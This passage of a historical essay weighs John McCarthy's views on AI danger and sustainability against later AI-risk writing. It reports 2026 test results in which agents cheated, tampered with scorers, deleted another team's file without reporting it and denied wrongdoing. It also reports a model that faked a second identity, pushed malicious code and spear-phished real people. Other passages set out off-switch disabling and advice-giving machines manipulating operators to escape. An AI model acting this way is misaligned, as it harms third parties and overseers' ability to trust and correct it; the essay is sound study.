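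Weizenbaum is more convincing about what his book says, since he could quote it. The argument about therapy is more even. McCarthy judged a treatment by whether it works, and Weizenbaum rightly answered that this depends on what counts as working. But whether patients do come to see themselves as objects is a question of fact, and Weizenbaum offered no evidence on it in his reply.

Two of McCarthy's Stanford colleagues were milder. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought even readers who were not alarmed could use the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg sent McCarthy his own review that March. Lederberg (1976) dismissed much of the book as assertions of personal faith, but found one idea persuasive, that compassion and judgment need a lifetime's experience of being human.

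Lederberg also doubted that people could write out in detail the programs that the hardest problems need. Such programs would have to grow, and people might then solve problems with them without understanding how. He warned against trusting such a program just because its designers had been clever. It would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". McCarthy had recognized in his 1972 letter that AI might come this way, but he expected it to come mainly through understanding.

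The two men did not move closer to agreement. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his review or, as Weizenbaum preferred to say, to correct it.

### How the forecasts have fared

McCarthy's worst mistake was about the climate. He wrote that it was still controversial whether carbon dioxide was warming the earth, or whether the recent warm years were a statistical fluctuation or caused by changes in the sun. He recommended a paper called *Why Global Warming Would be Good for You*. But according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980*, by the end of the 1970s scientists considered warming the most likely outcome and expected it to become evident around 2000. Replying to people who told him they didn't "believe in" global warming, the climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote in *Climate Change* that decades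 of accumulated evidence had made it well established (Schneider 2008). The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024, the warmest year measured up to then, was about 1.55°C above the late-nineteenth-century level.

In a passage that Anatoly_Vorobey reproduces, apparently from McCarthy's own pages, McCarthy explains how he came to this view. He had been fairly neutral until 1999, then moved towards the sceptics because so many scientists were "refusing to be stampeded by the politicians". This reason is odd because it relies on how other scientists behaved, while McCarthy told everyone else to do the arithmetic.

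In case he was wrong, McCarthy suggested using more nuclear power, putting small quantities of aerosols in the upper atmosphere, and felling northern forests, storing the wood in swamps and replanting. He concluded, "But probably we'd better wait and see." His advice on nuclear power would have cut emissions if more countries had followed it. His advice to wait is harder to defend, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. He could use his method to show that a remedy exists, but not to estimate how much damage people would do before they used it.

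He was also wrong about electric cars. He first wrote that they would replace oil if batteries became good enough, and that otherwise liquid hydrogen would do. In 2003 he added that it didn't look like batteries would make it "in spite of enormous expenditures", and in 2006 he thanked BMW for demonstrating hydrogen. Electric cars made up over a fifth of new cars sold in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. People bought more than 17 million of them, most of which ran on batteries alone, while hydrogen cars remain rare.

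Solar power followed a similar course. *Frequently Asked Questions About Nuclear Energy*, one of the companion pages, predicts that solar electricity will probably stay expensive as a main source and that nuclear will remain cheaper. Since 2010 the cost of electricity from large new solar plants has fallen by about 90%, and in many countries it is now cheaper than electricity from new nuclear plants. Storage, which McCarthy gave as the reason for the high cost, is still a problem, though cheaper batteries have eased it.

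These two mistakes do little to weaken his main argument, which required only one adequate source of energy and one adequate way to run a car. The world has turned out to have more options than he thought. He had also been wrong in the other direction, admitting that around the 1970s he had been convinced the world would run out of easily pumped oil by 2000. His mistake about warming is more serious, because he misjudged the harm that an abundant resource can do. His calculations deal with supply, so they help little in judging such harm. He gave no calculation for biodiversity, only the opinion that few "important or individually interesting" species were disappearing.

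His forecast on hunger was too hopeful. He put the number of malnourished people at 800 million in 1996 and expected it to fall to about 400 million by 2010, though he put a question mark after the date. The United Nations estimate for 2024 was about 673 million. McCarthy blamed hunger on bad government, and he may well have been right. But if so, having enough farmland and fertiliser is a poor guide to whether people will eat.

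In 2008 the website Edge asked a number of thinkers what they had changed their minds about. McCarthy (2008) answered in *Attitudes Trump Facts* that he had expected readers of his pages to write to him about specific problems, such as the erosion of farmland. Some did, but most of the letters, friendly or hostile, were about his attitude. He concluded that people's view of the future comes at least as much from personality as from facts, and that they "look for facts to support their attitudes". He presented this as a discovery about his readers, but it also fits his own response to Weizenbaum, whose book he had attributed to politics, and probably his change of view on global warming. Optimists and pessimists would still get the same result from the landfill calculation, though they might disagree about who should live near the landfill.

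## Where later writers on AI risk part from him

Later writers on AI risk have mostly passed over McCarthy's views on danger. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the subject to a wide audience, credits him with organising the Dartmouth workshop and quotes his complaint that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. Neither passage has anything to do with risk. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, drew up a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from 1863 to 1993, and left McCarthy out. In a history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy (2016), Muehlhauser does name him, as an example of early optimism. He cites a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy founded the Stanford project to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. (By 1972 McCarthy was allowing for five hundred years.)

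The friendliest notice appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a favourite subject. In the week McCarthy died, Anatoly_Vorobey recommended McCarthy's sustainability pages there and predicted that thinking machines would one day honour his memory. The post does not discuss whether such machines might be dangerous.

These writers criticise McCarthy only as one of AI's founders. Bostrom writes that the pioneers mostly did not consider the possibility of machines more intelligent than people, and that they "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought" to safety. In an endnote, he makes exceptions for Norbert Wiener, Ed Fredkin, Jack Good and Marvin Minsky. The documents of 1972 show that McCarthy belongs among these exceptions, at least in private. He expected machines to overtake people within one generation of computers, and he described a machine that gains control of its designer.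 He also attended the Serbelloni meeting, where, as Powell found, the group discussed "aids for political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

Bostrom could hardly have known this, because McCarthy's published work of the period gave little sign of it and Powell's history appeared nine years after *Superintelligence*. The charge is also partly fair as a description of McCarthy's priorities, since he saw the danger but wrote only a paragraph about it before returning to his work on logic.

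A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks?* suggested that the founders were calm because clever people who start thinking about AI imagine a machine that reasons logically and obeys orders in ordinary language. On this account, their intuitions come from giving orders to humans, who work out what someone means without effort, so they overlook how hard that is. The explanation fits the Advice Taker quite well, but McCarthy himself is an awkward case, since he knew common sense was hard and spent much of his career on it for that reason.

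### Minsky's warning

Minsky, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop with McCarthy, warned of three risks in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. People who leave a servant to choose the means may find out too late that it has misunderstood their goals. They may also deceive themselves into thinking they have clear goals and need only express them. The worst risk comes from programs that make themselves more and more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" could then lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

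The last of these is close to what McCarthy wrote to Michie about self-improving systems, but McCarthy and Minsky drew different lessons. McCarthy thought precautions and understanding would make such a system safe. Minsky thought people's goals are ambiguous, so a designer could understand the program perfectly and still give it the wrong aim. McCarthy's advice-only system is a partial answer, because someone who can't state in advance what they want may still recognise it when a machine describes the results of several possible actions.

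### Whether someone has to build the drives in

McCarthy's best argument about drives is that human desires don't come automatically with intelligence. Most later writers on risk agree. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. But he rejected McCarthy's inference that a machine without human-like drives won't seek power.

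The reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with very different final goals have the same subgoals. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, protecting one's goals from change, and gaining resources.

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and that there is a 10% chance of someone switching it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.90 if it leaves its off switch alone, and 0.99 if it disables the switch first, at a 1% risk of damaging itself and failing. So it disables the switch, even though it has no fear of death and nobody programmed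 it to protect itself. The result would be the same if its job were to fetch medicine or sort letters.

McCarthy wanted machines to pursue goals within constraints. In this case, a penalty of more than 0.09 for touching the switch would make the robot leave it alone. But the robot might then lock the door or talk its owner out of pressing the switch, and the designers would have to foresee each of these actions. McCarthy's own story about the robot R781 shows how badly such penalties can combine.

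Russell prefers to make the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 in nine cases out of ten but does harm worth −5 in the tenth, and the owner presses the off switch only in that case. With the switch disabled, the robot can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4. With the switch working, it can expect 0.9, so it has a reason to keep the switch. This depends on the owner pressing it for good reasons, and Russell admits that people are irrational and inconsistent. Like McCarthy, he still thinks designers can produce a machine without the dangerous drive. But McCarthy expected the drive to be absent if designers did nothing, while Russell and Omohundro expect it to appear.

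Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had earlier imagined a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer, killing the person who asked. He blamed the mistake of promoting a subgoal to a final goal. McCarthy had a rule against something similar, that a robot's subgoals should not become independent of the goals they serve. The rule would help if solving the problem had started out as a way of serving people. But it would not stop the machine from taking the matter, because more computing power does help solve the problem.

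The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to McCarthy's view. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, quotes him as saying that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker thinks AI could solve problems with no desire to dominate anyone. That is a good reply to films about robot armies, which Russell also calls silly, but it doesn't address the coffee robot, which poses a risk without any such desire.

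Shermer adds that disaster needs a long chain of events, any of which might not happen, and that predictions of apocalypse have never come true. The length of this chain is a fair reason to give the worst outcomes a lower probability, but the failed predictions are weak evidence, since nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

### What AI agents did in 2026

By 2026 researchers could look for such behaviour in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software as well as writing text. In December the testing company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal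 (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

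The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden "flag" without going outside set limits. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor checked their reasoning and actions. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These rates are minimums because the monitor can miss cases. When the testers asked afterwards, most models did not admit to doing anything wrong.

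A more serious case came from a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with access to the live internet. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Willison, a programmer who quotes AISI at length, reports that the model opened an account, proposed the code to the project's maintainer, and created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse it. It also turned to spear-phishing (sending deceptive emails to chosen targets).

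AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought they were part of the exercise, it badly misjudged its situation, but it had less reason to think it could hurt anyone.

Most of these findings show models following rules poorly. The agent that deleted another team's file was carelessly doing the job its user had given it. A model that searches for the flag outside the permitted limits is also pursuing the goal of the test. In a review of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic similarly found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

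Tampering with the scorer is better evidence of an unintended goal, because the agent gets a high score without doing the work the score should measure. This resembles the reward-button machine in McCarthy's 1972 letter. But Gray Swan's rate also counts careless and forbidden shortcuts, so the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't measure how often it had a goal of its own.

AISI gave Mythos 5 its final goal, but nobody told it to invent a supporter or manipulate a maintainer. It adopted these subgoals because they would help with the challenge, which is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts. It would have had the same reason to adopt them whether or not it thought the maintainer was real. Because this was a hacking challenge, the incident is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. It also didn't show a model seeking power for its own sake or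 trying to keep its influence after the task was over. McCarthy could therefore still say that machines don't develop human-like drives by themselves, but he would find it harder to say that this keeps them from trying to manipulate people.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and McCarthy would probably have sympathised. Yet Moody also finds the agents' behaviour worrying. In one case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They made an account whose name matched the administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter.

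### Whether the builders understand what they build

McCarthy's case for safety was strongest when he assumed that people would build AI by understanding intelligence and would write its knowledge as sentences they could read. He wrongly thought this approach was the most likely to succeed.

The developers of today's leading models start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. They give it examples or tasks, score its output, and use an automatic procedure to change the numbers slightly to improve the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. People choose the data and the scoring, but nobody reads the changes or could say what most of them do. The process resembles McCarthy's self-improving system in the way that worried him, because it produces improvements that humans don't understand, but the developers can stop, test the model and train it differently. When they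 train a model on rewards, the score also has the same role as the button.

Someone who shares McCarthy's optimism could reply that developers have a good deal of control without such understanding. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". Gray Swan's results also support this reply, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shermer makes the related argument that gradual progress gives people time to build in checks at every stage.

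This is real progress, but it rests on trial and error. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios is good evidence about similar scenarios and weaker evidence about situations nobody thought to test. Lederberg warned in 1976 that experience was the only way people could validate programs they did not understand. Experience becomes a poorer guide if models can recognize a test and behave better during it.

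Powell reports that the Serbelloni group proposed another remedy for the loss of control, research on "program-understanding-programs". Researchers now do something similar when they look for patterns inside a trained model, as Anthropic did with emotions, but this falls well short of determining a model's reasons.

### Advice and delay

The AISI incident offers some support for McCarthy's idea of an advice-only system. Mythos 5 could not have opened accounts or approached a maintainer if it had only been able to answer questions. Taking away a machine's ability to act prevents a class of accidents, including many caused by carelessness.

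The usual objection is that giving advice is also a way of acting. In a 1970 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Good considered the idea that people could always switch off an ultraintelligent machine. He replied that the machine could recommend who should operate it. At first it would need only to make recommendations that seem sensible, such as paying the operators well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. McCarthy's letter, two years later, doesn't address this possibility.

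Vinge made the point again in 1993 with a thought experiment about prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoners would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. A year of the prisoners' thought would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, so the jailers would have little chance to consider what was happening. Russell adds that nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary humans, let alone one that could contain a superintelligent machine.

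These objections apply mainly to a machine that is much cleverer than its users and pursues its own goal. With weaker systems, people could ask several separately built machines the same question and compare the answers. This would catch many errors, but not those the machines all share because of similar training.

Another objection is that people won't limit machines to giving advice. Muehlhauser quotes Cade, who argued in 1966 that any nation that paid for a superhuman machine would use it to make major policy decisions, and that other nations would then have to do the same or accept domination. Cade was predicting how people would act under competition, whereas McCarthy was asking what they could safely do.

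So far events have supported Cade, even where the stakes are small. An assistant that buys a train ticket is more useful than one that only describes the consequences of buying it, and companies now build agents that carry out work for their users. Gray Swan tests how these agents behave as they work.

McCarthy also proposed putting off policy until people knew more. This has some merit, because a government writing detailed rules for AI in 1972 would probably have designed them for logical programs, and they would have fitted today's trained models badly. Good himself suggested in 1982 that people might have to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics.

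Bostrom partly agrees with McCarthy. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a later chapter of *Superintelligence*, he proposes that people defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs. But he assumes that they have already solved the problem of control, a condition McCarthy did not set when he proposed asking the machine about its own use.

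Good had also argued, in 1970, that it was not too early to consider the matter, even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, because its effects would be so large. He wanted an association to study it and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The computer scientist Andrew Ng later compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a distant risk can still call for work now, because when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive.

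Moravec accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he argued for haste because he thought a culture has to keep growing to survive plagues, asteroids and other dangers. McCarthy might have liked this argument, which resembles his own view that progress is safer than stagnation. It supports building the machines but gives no reason to put off work on making them safe.

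McCarthy could have accepted much of this without contradicting himself, since he had listed the good behaviour of robots among the problems for research. Postponing policy need not delay that research, but after Serbelloni the two tended to be postponed together. According to Powell, Michie asked for £4,000 to continue the group's work for two years, though Lord Balfour had told him that the other members showed little support for this. Michie then tried to hold another meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants.
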